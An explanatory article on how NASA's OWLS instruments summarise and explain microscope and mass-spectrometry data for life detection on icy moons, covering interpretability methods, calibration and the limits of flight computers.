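The team took OWLS to Mono Lake for a week, where crowding was the main difficulty. The test began in June 2022, according to Universe Today. The team collected water early each morning from depths of 5 and 35 metres, recorded data with the six instruments during the day, and ran the analysis software in the evening. The microscopes alone produced hundreds of gigabytes a day, but the summary products let the scientists review each day's videos in 10 to 20 minutes.

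Particles crossed paths so often in the holographic videos that HELM tracked them poorly, which made it hard for the classifier to recognise swimmers. The quality checks flagged the problem on the first day of fieldwork, and the warnings continued. On the fourth and last day, the scientists prepared a diluted sample, but an instrument problem prevented them from recording it properly.

The warnings had led to a sensible decision, but the team could not find out whether dilution would have restored the tracking. Even with people working beside the instruments, three days passed between the first warning and the attempted correction.

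People found the two swimming organisms in the motion history images within about ten minutes of starting to review HELM's products. One had left a clear zigzag across the image. The other had moved steadily in a different direction from the drifting particles around it, and its motion would have been easy to overlook without the particles' streaks for comparison.

FAME worked much better, because only a small fraction of the particles glowed strongly. It detected about 23 times as many glowing particles in water from a depth of 5 metres as in water from 35 metres, where there is less light for photosynthesis. Most had the colours of chlorophyll, as the team expected in a lake known for its green algae. FAME also detected a rare group with different colours, which the team thought might contain a green fluorescent protein. None of the glowing cells was swimming.

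Universe Today reported that OWLS had used its software to find chemical and cellular evidence of life without human intervention. That is a reasonable description of how FAME detected the algae, but people identified the swimmers from images that the software had prepared.

The crude picture therefore revealed two organisms that the more refined analysis had not brought to anyone's attention. HELM had tracked at least the zigzagging one, because the team later refocused a crop of it and HELM makes crops only from particles it has tracked. Wronkiewicz and colleagues do not report the swimming probability the classifier gave either organism. The failure probably came after detection, when the software had to build complete tracks and recognise swimming among many confused paths.

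A motion history image takes fewer processing steps than the tracks do, so the analysis has fewer ways to fail, but someone has to look at the image. A five-hour contact at 34 kbit/s could carry about 215 of these images if the lander sent nothing else. A mission could reasonably send one for nearly every video and send the larger crops only for videos that looked interesting. This would be especially useful early on, before the team knew whether the tracker worked well in the local water.

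Two organisms at one lake are still weak evidence of how well people can spot swimmers in these images. Nobody marked all the swimmers in the Mono Lake videos, so the number that both the software and the scientists missed is unknown. Crowding also makes the images harder to read because more paths cross and partly hide one another. The test more strongly supports sending quality data, which gave an early warning and used almost no bandwidth.

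### Summarising chemical data

Data from the OWLS mass spectrometer need a different kind of summary. Different molecules leave the instrument's fine tube at different times, and the detector then sorts them by the ratio of mass to electric charge. The recording is a large grid of counts, with time on one axis and this ratio on the other. An amino acid, for example, appears as a small peak at a particular place in the grid, and much of the rest is background.

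*Autonomous CE Mass-Spectra Examination (ACME) for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS)*, by Steffen Mauceri and colleagues, describes software that summarises these recordings. ACME finds the peaks and extracts the raw data around each one. It also identifies distinct regions of background and describes them with parameters that take up much less space than the original counts.

The pieces of raw data serve much the same purpose as HELM's crops. A chemist can remeasure a peak and judge from its shape whether it might be two overlapping compounds or a burst of noise. The background description helps scientists interpret the absence of compounds that ACME did not find. If the background was low where an amino acid's peak should have been, the sample probably contained little of that amino acid, but a high background could have hidden a weak peak.

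ACME makes the data 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A 100-megabyte recording shrinks to between 100 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, which the lander could send in 24 seconds to 4 minutes. JPL says OWLS as a whole reduces data by 1,000 to 10,000 times, but ACME reaches at most 1,000 times, and HELM and FAME are close to 1,000 times.

According to Eos, Mauceri and colleagues tested ACME's peak detection on data from laboratory samples and simulated compressing and transmitting the results. They found that ACME kept most of the scientifically relevant information. This is encouraging for clear peaks, but the lost information could matter a great deal if it included faint traces of an important compound. ACME cannot extract the data around a peak it has not recognised, and a general description of the background would not preserve the peak's shape. Water from an icy moon may also produce background patterns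 that laboratory samples do not.

### What a summary can lose

All three programs leave out data that someone might later want. HELM's coordinates and crops cover only the particles it tracked, so a cell too faint or too far out of focus to track may appear only as a trace in the motion history image, or not at all. HELM also omits most of the detail of well-tracked cells. It may have followed a cell for 200 frames and kept only one or five crops, which might not show the moment when the cell changed shape or touched another.

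If the lander keeps the original recording, scientists who suspected that HELM had ignored faint cells could lower its detection threshold and ask for a new summary. Deleting the recording permanently loses any information the summary left out.

Scientists could also request part of a video. A 200-by-200-pixel window cut from all 300 frames would take up 12 megabytes without compression. The lander could send it in about 47 minutes, well within one five-hour contact. They would see everything that happened in that area, including any particles the tracker had missed.

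Storage space limits this protection. The 300 or so videos needed for a good chance of recording a one-in-a-hundred signal would take up 377 gigabytes before compression. A lander without enough room would have to delete some of them before anyone on Earth had seen more than a summary. If it used its own rankings to decide which to delete, a mistake in those rankings could be impossible to correct.

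Keeping the raw data also cannot reveal anything the instruments did not record. OWLS filters out particles larger than about 40 to 50 micrometres before the water reaches the microscopes, so a bigger organism would not appear in the videos.

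## Models that scientists can interpret, and ways to explain their decisions

The track coordinates HELM sends show scientists how a particle moved, but not why the classifier gave it a high or low probability of swimming. The OWLS team avoided the most complex models, but the model it chose was still too large to read, so the team also needed a post-hoc explanation.

### How 23 numbers become a probability

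HELM's classifier receives only the 23 movement features of each track, not images, so a particle's shape does not affect the result.

Wronkiewicz and colleagues tried three kinds of model on these features. In the random forest, each tree sorts tracks into groups through a series of questions, then estimates the probability that a track shows a swimmer from the training tracks in the same group. If nine out of ten of those showed swimmers, the estimate is 90%. The forest averages its trees' estimates, so three trees with estimates of 90%, 60% and 30% would give a probability of 60%.

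Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but training adds them one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A support vector classifier instead finds the boundary that separates swimmers from drifting particles by the widest margin, and the software converts a track's position relative to that boundary into a probability.

The team compared the models by cross-validation. They divided the labelled data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this so that each part was tested once. They also kept highly similar experiments from appearing in both training and test data, because a model tested on near-copies of its training examples would seem better than it was.

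| Model | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Simple accuracy would have been misleading because only 27% of the labelled tracks showed swimming, so a model that labelled every track as non-swimming would be right 73% of the time. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen swimmer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-swimmer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

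F1 depends on where the team sets the threshold for calling a track a swimmer. It combines precision, the share of marked tracks that are swimmers, with recall, the share of real swimmers that the model marks. The standard definition is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum, though Wronkiewicz and colleagues call it the arithmetic mean. The difference matters when precision and recall are far apart. A model that marked only real swimmers but found just a fifth of them would have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.33.

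If the random forest's precision and recall were both 0.78, it would find about 166 of the 213 labelled swimmers, miss 47 and wrongly mark 47 other tracks as swimmers. That is useful for choosing which videos to send but far too unreliable for announcing a discovery. The forest was about 75 times slower than the other two models, but all three took less than a second, so the team chose it for its accuracy.

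The team decided against neural networks because they are harder to interpret, need much more training data and use more computing power. With only 778 labelled tracks, the lack of data was a good reason on its own. Interpretability is a weaker reason, because a person can follow a track through one tree but not through hundreds at once. When tuning the forest, the team considered versions with up to 1,000 trees, each up to 100 questions deep.

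### Dividing a prediction among its features

To find out what the forest had learned, Wronkiewicz and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's features. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a group's winnings according to what each player had contributed. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

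$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights this change by the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

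Suppose a model used only two features, how sharply a particle turned and how fast it moved, and gave these predictions for one track. The numbers are invented.

| Features available | Predicted probability of swimming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Turning only | 60% |
| Speed only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

If turning comes first, it raises the prediction from 30% to 60%, a gain of 30 points. If it comes after speed, it raises the prediction from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50. The Shapley value of turning averages the two gains equally, which gives 40 points. Speed adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 60 points, the difference between the starting prediction of 30% and the final one of 90%.

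With 23 features, the SHAP formula considers about 4.2 million groups of features to explain each feature's contribution. Faster SHAP methods exist for tree-based models, but the calculation can still strain a small flight computer.

The two most influential features in the OWLS forest both compared a track with the others in the same video. A particle's "swimming" score rose sharply if it changed direction much more than the others, and usually fell if it ended up travelling in almost the same direction as them. Slow tracks also tended to score lower. Only two of the ten features based on speed and acceleration were among the ten most influential.

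From this, Wronkiewicz and colleagues inferred that the classifier would probably do worse in two cases. One is when a video contains only one track, because the classifier has nothing to compare it with. The other is when many cells swim in the same direction, since each would look normal beside the others. Some bacteria on Earth swim this way, guided by a magnetic field.

The first weakness could conflict with the remedy for crowding, because a lander that diluted its sample to help the tracker would also remove some of the drifting grains that make a swimmer stand out. The team could measure the effect with existing data by deleting all but one track from the labelled videos and running the classifier again. Revealing weaknesses like this is probably the best use of SHAP on a mission, because engineers can then test for a specific failure before launch.

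### Whether 80% means 80%

To check the models' calibration, Wronkiewicz and colleagues grouped test tracks by predicted probability and counted the real swimmers in each group. If a group had an average prediction of 75% but only 60% of its tracks were swimmers, the model would be overconfident in that range. All three models were overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others.

The team corrected the model's scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed share of swimmers but never gives a higher score a lower probability. Suppose four equally large groups with scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% contained 10%, 50%, 40% and 90% swimmers. The middle two results are out of order, so the method gives both groups their average, 45%. The outer two groups get 10% and 90%. The team again used cross-validation, so that the correction came from tracks the model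 had not been trained on. The correction made the probabilities more accurate, although some errors remained.

A correction made in the laboratory also assumes that swimmers will be about as common on the mission as they were in the labelled data. Suppose that a score of 80% is calibrated for the laboratory data, where 27% of tracks are swimmers. If only one track in a thousand were a swimmer on Enceladus, and swimmers and grains looked the same as they had in the laboratory, a track with that score would have only about a 1% chance of being a swimmer.

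This would not change the order of the tracks, so the lander could still send the most promising ones first. But the number would badly mislead anyone who took it as the chance of having found life. The ground team could recalculate it for a range of assumptions about how common swimmers are, and publishing the resulting range would be safer than publishing the lander's own figure.

Crowded water causes a different error because it changes the tracks themselves. In one crowded laboratory video with a single real swimmer, HELM gave many tracks probabilities of 40% to 60%. Isotonic regression could correct these probabilities only if the calibration data included similarly crowded videos.

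### Explaining why something is new

A classifier can only sort observations into the categories it was trained on, so it is poorly suited to finding something nobody expected. Novelty detection looks for observations that do not fit the data collected so far. Most of these methods produce only a score, which leaves scientists to work out what was unusual. DEMUD (Discovery via Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data) also gives a reason for each observation it selects.

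*Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019) describes how it works. DEMUD uses singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to find a small number of patterns that account for most of the variation in the data already examined. It then tries to rebuild each remaining observation from those patterns. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the observation and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt version, the difference between them is the residual:

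$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

DEMUD treats observations with larger residuals as more novel. It selects the observation with the largest residual, shows that residual as the reason, adds the observation to its model and repeats the process. Similar observations will then have small residuals, so the method does not keep selecting the same kind of thing.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each spectrum has two peaks. In three earlier spectra, the peaks had heights of 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and 3 and 6, so they share a pattern in which the second peak is twice as high as the first. A new spectrum has peaks of 2 and 7. The closest match that fits the pattern is 3.2 and 6.4, which leaves a residual of −1.2 and +0.6. From the residual, a scientist can see at once that the first peak is too low, and the second too high, to fit the pattern.

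The example also shows how a residual can mislead. A chemist might reasonably say that the first peak is normal and the second is 3 units too high. DEMUD attributes most of the mismatch to the first peak because it measures the mismatch from the nearest point on the pattern, without any information about which substance caused the change. The residual accounts exactly for the score, but scientists still have to work out the cause.

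Residuals are less helpful for photographs. *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets* (2018) notes that a list of unexpected pixel values is very difficult to interpret. It instead uses a neural network to convert each image into features, applies DEMUD to those features and turns the residual back into a picture. The resulting explanation is easier to look at but is no longer a direct account of the calculation, because it includes any distortion in the network or in the final picture.

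Planetary scientists have tried such methods on real data. Kiri Wagstaff of JPL and colleagues introduced DEMUD in 2013 and reported that it had found very rare items of scientific value in work with planetary scientists. Hannah Kerner and colleagues later compared several novelty detectors on images taken through different colour filters by the Curiosity rover on Mars. Some methods were better at finding unusual shapes, while others, including one based on principal components and closely related to DEMUD, were better at finding unusual colours. Kerner and colleagues judged that autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, gave the most useful visual explanations. So a neural network can sometimes be easier to explain than a simpler method, at least when the data are images.

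An unusual observation may also be a fault. A residual confined to a single channel could indicate a burst of noise, while a group of related peaks would be harder to dismiss. Scientists therefore have reason to check the residual before using downlink for the full recording.

### Mass spectra at NASA Goddard

Most of the recent work on explaining possible chemical signs of life has involved NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which helps build mass spectrometers for planetary missions. One is the Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer (MOMA) on the planned Rosalind Franklin rover. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that NASA plans to start by using machine learning on MOMA data after they reach Earth, to help scientists decide what the rover should do next. A mistake at that stage would do less harm than one made on board, because the scientists would have the data and could check them.

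Training data are scarce for instruments like Curiosity's chemistry laboratory. In *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology*, Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this with transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one task to a related one. They trained models on the more plentiful data from commercial and flight-like instruments and found that some of what the models had learned carried over to Curiosity's instrument. The mission archive, however, often lacked details of how the instrument had been operated. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise a change of instrument settings instead of a change in the sample, and an explanation based on the recorded features might not reveal the mistake.

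Other work studies carbon dioxide that has been in contact with seawater. Its carbon and oxygen atoms come in lighter and heavier forms, called isotopes, and life on Earth alters the balance between them. *Predicting the Seawater Chemistry of an Ocean World Using Machine Learning* (2021) used 848 measurements of this gas to train a model that could identify the composition of the water. The researchers then turned to the harder problem of telling whether the water had contained life. Clough (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Ocean Worlds Biosignatures and Seawater Chemistry*, warns that non-living chemistry can imitate the isotopic effect of life and that the surroundings can hide it.

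*Local-NPDR* (2025), from the University of Tulsa, Goddard and other institutions, tests whether explanations can help catch these errors. The team made salty water resembling that of Europa and Enceladus and analysed 174 samples, 63 of which were biotic (had a biological signal). They selected five of 104 features, then trained a random forest of 5,000 trees on 140 samples. It correctly classified 31 of the remaining 34 (91.2%), with one false positive and two false negatives. The researchers chose a split of the data that gave a typical result, but with so few test samples, one more mistake would have lowered the score by about three percentage points.

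The new method checks whether a prediction fits the forest's usual pattern. It takes the forest's label for a sample as given and compares that sample with the others. If the label is right, the features that normally separate biotic from abiotic samples should also separate this sample from those with the opposite label, and these features receive positive scores. A mislabeled sample will tend to resemble the opposite group on those features, so the scores will be low or negative. The team treats a low total score as a warning.

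| Forest's prediction | Correct? | Forest's probability | Total explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotic | Yes | 82.1% | 19.4 |
| Abiotic | Yes | 81.3% | 100.6 |
| Biotic | No | 55.5% | −33.4 |
| Abiotic | No | 63.3% | −67.6 |

The forest's own probability had already separated the right answers from the wrong ones in the four test samples that make the method look very effective. It also worked better than the new score across the training data. Both kinds of false prediction had higher average totals than the correct abiotic predictions, but the method relies on false predictions having lower totals.

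For the full test, the researchers flagged any sample with a probability below 75% or a total below 25. This caught two of the three errors but missed the third, a false negative. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary. A threshold of 25 would also have flagged the correctly classified biotic sample in the table, which had a total of 19.4, so a team applying the rule strictly would have set aside a real signal.

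In one trial on simulated data, where the researchers knew which features mattered, the forest made 17 errors on 60 test samples. The new method flagged 26 samples, of which 12 were errors and 14 were correct predictions. An older method, which scrambles a sample's feature values and measures how much the forest's accuracy falls, flagged 12 samples, of which 10 were errors, so it found nearly as many errors with far fewer false alarms.

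The researchers also tried SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to artificial examples close to the sample. Total scores from each method failed to separate right from wrong predictions in one of the three simulations. The comparison is not very informative for SHAP, because its values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as in the two-feature example above. The total therefore adds no information to the forest's output. Any extra information would be in how SHAP divided the prediction among the features.

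None of these methods can show that a sample from Enceladus contains life. They compare it with samples made on Earth, and an unfamiliar environment could make a false prediction look normal. They are better suited to choosing which samples to measure again.

### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Da Poian and colleagues consider black-box models a key obstacle to trust in life detection and want NASA to invest in "transparent and explainable" methods. Those two requirements can lead to very different choices. In a widely cited 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high.

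Rudin argues mainly that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts have used.

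*Local-NPDR* takes nearly the opposite view of decision trees, holding that a single tree is not accurate enough for most applications, which is why researchers developed random forests. It does accept that accuracy and explainability do not always conflict. Supporters of neural networks can argue further that HELM's 23 features describe only movement, and that someone had to think of each one. A network trained on the video itself could learn to use changes in a cell's shape, or a pattern nobody had thought to measure, and researchers could try to explain its successes afterwards.

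Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different data. Rudin's case is strongest for data like the input to HELM's classifier, which is a short list of measurements with clear physical meanings. The OWLS comparison did not test a small decision tree on its own, so the accuracy gained by using a forest is unknown. If a tree with ten questions had an AUC of 0.90, it would be hard to justify hundreds of trees to gain another 0.02, but the forest would be worthwhile if the single tree reached only 0.75. Neural networks have a much stronger case for holograms and photographs, because single pixels mean little and someone would have to define good features before building a readable model.

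HELM's features also illustrate a known fault of SHAP. To estimate a prediction without a certain feature, many versions of SHAP replace that feature's value with values from other tracks. But three of HELM's features depend on each other, because a track's length equals its average speed multiplied by its duration. If a particle moves at an average of 4 pixels per frame for 200 frames, its track must be 800 pixels long. SHAP might combine that speed and duration with a length of 100 pixels from another track, and the explanation would then depend partly on how the forest responds to a track that cannot exist.

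Importance can also be split among related features that carry the same information, so that each seems unimportant. This may partly explain why so few of the speed and acceleration features ranked highly in Wronkiewicz and colleagues' analysis. Removing them because of their low rank could therefore do more harm than expected. A safer check is to retrain the forest without the whole group and measure how much worse it performs.

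Explanations of neural networks can also be unreliable. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, erased what trained networks had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. Other methods passed the test. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, found that changes too small for people to notice could greatly alter an explanation without changing the network's answer. They made these changes deliberately, but a mission could check whether ordinary camera noise has a similar effect.

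Even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are. If a map highlights the edge of a particle, a scientist still cannot tell whether the network responded to a cell wall or to a diffraction ring produced by the microscope.

Slow links are another reason to use readable models. Post-hoc explanations of single decisions usually accompany the results sent to Earth, so they reveal little about why the software rejected a cell it never reported. With a small decision tree, scientists could read the rejection rules before launch and notice, for example, that the tree would reject anything slower than a certain speed. SHAP can give some of the same warning when engineers apply it to many test tracks at once, as the OWLS team did, but only for the kinds of movement in their test data.

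### Better judgement or only more confidence

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily make people better at using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow it when they should have, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

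In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence. This suggests that a mission may benefit more from well-calibrated confidence than from elaborate explanations.

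Most of these volunteers were not experts, and a planetary scientist would know far more about the subject and have more time. But technical training may not be enough to keep people from misusing explanations. Among data scientists who used SHAP plots and a readable type of model, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that many trusted the displays too much and few could accurately describe what they showed.

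The OWLS team's experience does not show whether explanations help scientists catch a classifier's mistakes, because its scientists found the two swimmers at Mono Lake in motion history images, which show the data rather than explain the classifier. A better test would give scientists real summary products, some with deliberately wrong predictions, and show the explanations to only half of them. If the explanations worked, that half would catch more of the mistakes without rejecting more of the correct predictions. If the explanations only made those scientists more confident, the bandwidth would be better used for another crop of the original video.

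## What flight computers and slow links allow by way of explanation

HELM would run on a lander's flight processor, which is usually much slower than a current phone or laptop. Explaining a decision on board would leave less processor time for the analysis, and sending the explanation would leave less downlink capacity for the data. Some explanation methods would use a negligible amount of both, while others would need more computing than all of HELM or more data than its entire summary.

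### Why flight processors are slow

Spacecraft electronics must survive high-energy particles from the Sun and interstellar space. A particle that strikes a memory chip can flip a bit, which engineers call a single-event upset. A particle strike can also reset the processor or send the spacecraft into safe mode, where nonessential work stops until operators on Earth resolve the problem. Jupiter's radiation belts make these faults more likely near Europa.

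Manufacturers harden chips against radiation by making circuits sturdier and adding spare ones that can correct errors. These chips are expensive, need long testing and have few buyers, so missions tend to keep using designs that have already flown, even when those designs are decades behind consumer electronics.

Wronkiewicz and colleagues divide the processors available to future missions into two classes.

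| | Slower class | Faster class |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | RAD750, LEON | Snapdragon 855, High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) chip |
| Clock speed | Hundreds of megahertz (MHz) | Thousands of MHz |
| Typical memory | Megabytes | Gigabytes |
| Extra hardware for faster calculation | No | Yes |
| Estimated time for HELM to process one video | About 1,000 seconds | About 100 seconds |

The Curiosity and Perseverance rovers use the RAD750 processor. A LEON processor flew on LICIACube, a small satellite that observed NASA's DART spacecraft hitting an asteroid. Snapdragon chips, which are made for phones, are fast but not radiation-hardened. The Ingenuity helicopter carried an older one on Mars.

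JPL and the manufacturer Microchip Technology are developing the HPSC chip for NASA as a hardened processor, designed to provide up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports early indications of 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, but does not specify which calculations the figure is based on. JPL began testing the chip in February 2026, exposing it to radiation, extreme temperatures and shocks. In May, the tests still had several months to run, and NASA had not yet certified the chip for flight.

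### How much computing HELM needs

The OWLS team timed its software on 50 videos from each microscope, all recorded at Mono Lake. The field computer had a four-core 2.1 gigahertz Intel processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The team allowed processing to take up to ten times the length of the recording, or 200 seconds for a 20-second video, and both programs finished well within that limit.

| Stage | HELM (seconds) | FAME (seconds) |
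|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the frames and removing the background | 41.6 | 38.8 |
| Quality checks and overview images | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Finding and tracking particles | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Calculating features | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Predicting whether particles are swimming | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Preparing the summary products | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 125.3 | 112.1 |

The classifier accounts for only 0.2% of HELM's run time, so replacing the random forest with a small decision tree would save almost no time. A classifier 100 times slower would add about 20 seconds. Processor speed is therefore a weak reason to choose a simple classifier in this design, but a strong reason to avoid a neural network that has to read every frame.

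Quality checks and overview images take up about half of HELM's running time. The images include the motion history images in which scientists found the two swimmers at Mono Lake. Cutting this stage would save computing time, but scientists would lose some of the products they most need for checking the rest. A better way to save time would be to stop writing the intermediate files, about 5 gigabytes in total, that let HELM restart after an interruption. Wronkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a mission with enough memory could do without them. Specialised hardware could also speed up the work on individual pixels.

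Memory may be a harder limit than time. HELM used up to 1.9 gigabytes, while processors in the slower class typically have only megabytes. Engineers would have to rewrite the program to process each video in small pieces.

The estimate of about 1,000 seconds on a slower processor is based on tests for a different mission, Near-Earth Asteroid Scout (NEA Scout), a small spacecraft with a limited data link for which JPL developed onboard image analysis. When engineers moved this kind of software from the slower class of processor to the faster one, individual operations ran between 10 and 220 times faster, and the whole set ran 50 times faster. Wronkiewicz and colleagues used the factor of 10, which they describe as the most conservative. That factor avoids overstating the benefit of a faster processor, but it gives the most optimistic running time for a mission that has to use a slow one.

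The table below applies all three factors to HELM's time on the field computer, assuming the processor does nothing else during Enceladus's 33-hour day.

| Slowdown | Time per video | Videos per Enceladus day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 948 |
| 10 times | 21 minutes | 95 |
| 50 times | 1 hour 44 minutes | 19 |
| 220 times | 7 hours 39 minutes | 4 |

A five-hour contact can carry about 53 of HELM's larger bundles. If HELM ran 50 times slower, the lander could prepare only 19 bundles before the next contact, so ranking them would be unnecessary and most of the link would go unused. The lander would still do far better than one that sent whole videos, since a single losslessly compressed video takes three days to transmit. On Mars, however, a rover transmitting at 1,000 kbit/s could send the compressed video in about two and a half hours, which is less time than HELM would take to run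 if it were 220 times slower.

Measurements on a Snapdragon 855 support the estimate for the faster class. An OWLS program took 22.5 seconds on a single core to process 24 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size HELM uses for tracking. At that rate, 300 frames would take a little under five minutes.

### Detectors designed for a slow processor

NASA's Europa Clipper carries a flight computer of the slower class, a single-core RAD750 that runs at no more than 200 MHz, and scientists have had to fit their methods to it. The mission plan includes 46 close passes of Europa, and the instruments can collect far more data on each pass than the spacecraft can send. In *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper*, Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues (2019) designed detectors for hot spots, plumes and unusual surface materials. They ruled out deep neural networks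 because the processor could not run them.

The hot-spot detector converts each pixel from the thermal camera into an approximate temperature and flags any pixel above a threshold. The team tested it on 5,000 simulated observations with a threshold of 140 kelvin (−133 °C), high enough to rule out false positives. It could detect an area at 170 kelvin, similar to the warm fractures on Enceladus, even if the area filled only about a fifth of a pixel. The simulation left out radiation noise, so real images might produce some false positives. A pixel's position, its temperature and the threshold fully explain a detection, and they take up a few bytes.

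To find plumes, the software fits a circle to the edge of the moon, measures the brightness of 1,024 segments in a ring just outside it, and marks any segment much brighter than the others. On 308 images of Europa and other bodies, this method had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.52 for a fixed brightness threshold. The software sometimes misplaced the circle. In one image that showed Enceladus's plume but not the moon itself, it fitted a circle to stray pixels. If the software also sent the circle's centre and radius, which are only three numbers, a scientist could draw the circle on the image and see the mistake.

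The detectors for unusual materials work on spectra, which record how strongly each point on the surface reflects different wavelengths. The team compared DEMUD with an older method called RX, which gives each pixel the score

$$A(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the pixel's spectrum, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the scene's average spectrum, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how values at different wavelengths vary together. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the average in a way that is rare in that scene.

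Wagstaff and colleagues inserted mineral spectra into an observation of Europa by the Galileo spacecraft and checked how highly two methods, DEMUD and RX, ranked the altered pixel. Both ranked sulfur at or near the top. They did much worse on minerals that contain water, which look similar to Europa's icy surface. For one of these, ulexite, DEMUD gave the altered pixel an average rank of 391, worse than the 317 expected from choosing pixels at random. RX did better than DEMUD on most minerals.

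In *Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission*, Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues tested some of the methods on a PowerPC 750, a close relative of the RAD750. The hot-spot detector needed very little time or memory. A detector for changes in the charged particles around the spacecraft also ran fast enough to keep up with its instrument. RX needed too much memory and would have taken about 35 minutes per full-sized observation, extrapolating from smaller ones.

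The researchers also flipped bits at random while the programs were running. The hot-spot detector kept working at bit-flip rates many orders of magnitude above the rate expected at Jupiter, but RX was vulnerable even at the expected rate. One likely reason is that a single wrong value in the covariance matrix can change every pixel's score, while a wrong value in a thermal image affects only one pixel. RX also runs for longer and uses more memory. The expected number of flipped bits is proportional to the product of the two, so a calculation that needs ten times the memory and ten times as many instructions can expect 100 times as many flipped bits. A complicated explanation method would have the same problem.

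Wagstaff and colleagues concluded that missions are most likely to adopt simple, interpretable methods that use few resources. The hot-spot detector had all these qualities, but in 2020 Doran and colleagues were still looking for a way to get it into the mission's flight software. That same year, Amini and colleagues complained that large NASA missions do not regularly use even autonomous functions that have already worked in flight, and blamed the agency's culture.

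### The computing cost of an explanation

Wronkiewicz and colleagues do not report how long their SHAP analysis took, but the number of steps is easy to estimate. Suppose a forest has 100 trees, each ten questions deep with 64 leaves (the groups at the ends of its branches). To make a prediction, the software answers up to ten questions in each tree, or up to 1,000 in total. The times below are illustrative and assume, optimistically, that a 200 MHz processor completes one step in every clock cycle.

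| Calculation for one track | Approximate steps | Time at 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 1,000 | 5 microseconds |
| SHAP values by the fast method for trees | 640,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| LIME with 5,000 artificial examples | 5 million | 25 milliseconds |
| Shapley values estimated from 1,000 feature orderings | 23 million | 0.1 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values with one reference track | 8.4 billion | 42 seconds |
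| Exact Shapley values with 100 reference tracks | 839 billion | 70 minutes |

Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the software has to run the forest for all $2^{23}$ (about 8.4 million) combinations of known and missing features, filling in the missing values from a reference track. Using 100 reference tracks gives a better average but takes 100 times as long. The laboratory videos had an average of 19 labelled tracks per video, and explaining that many would take about 22 hours.

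The fast method for trees, TreeSHAP, avoids most of this work. A track can reach a leaf only by answering the questions on the way to it, so features that do not appear in those questions cannot affect the result there. With ten questions, no more than ten features matter at any leaf. The number of steps is roughly

$$T\times L\times D^{2}=100\times 64\times 10^{2}=640{,}000$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the depth. This is 640 times the work of a prediction but still takes only milliseconds.

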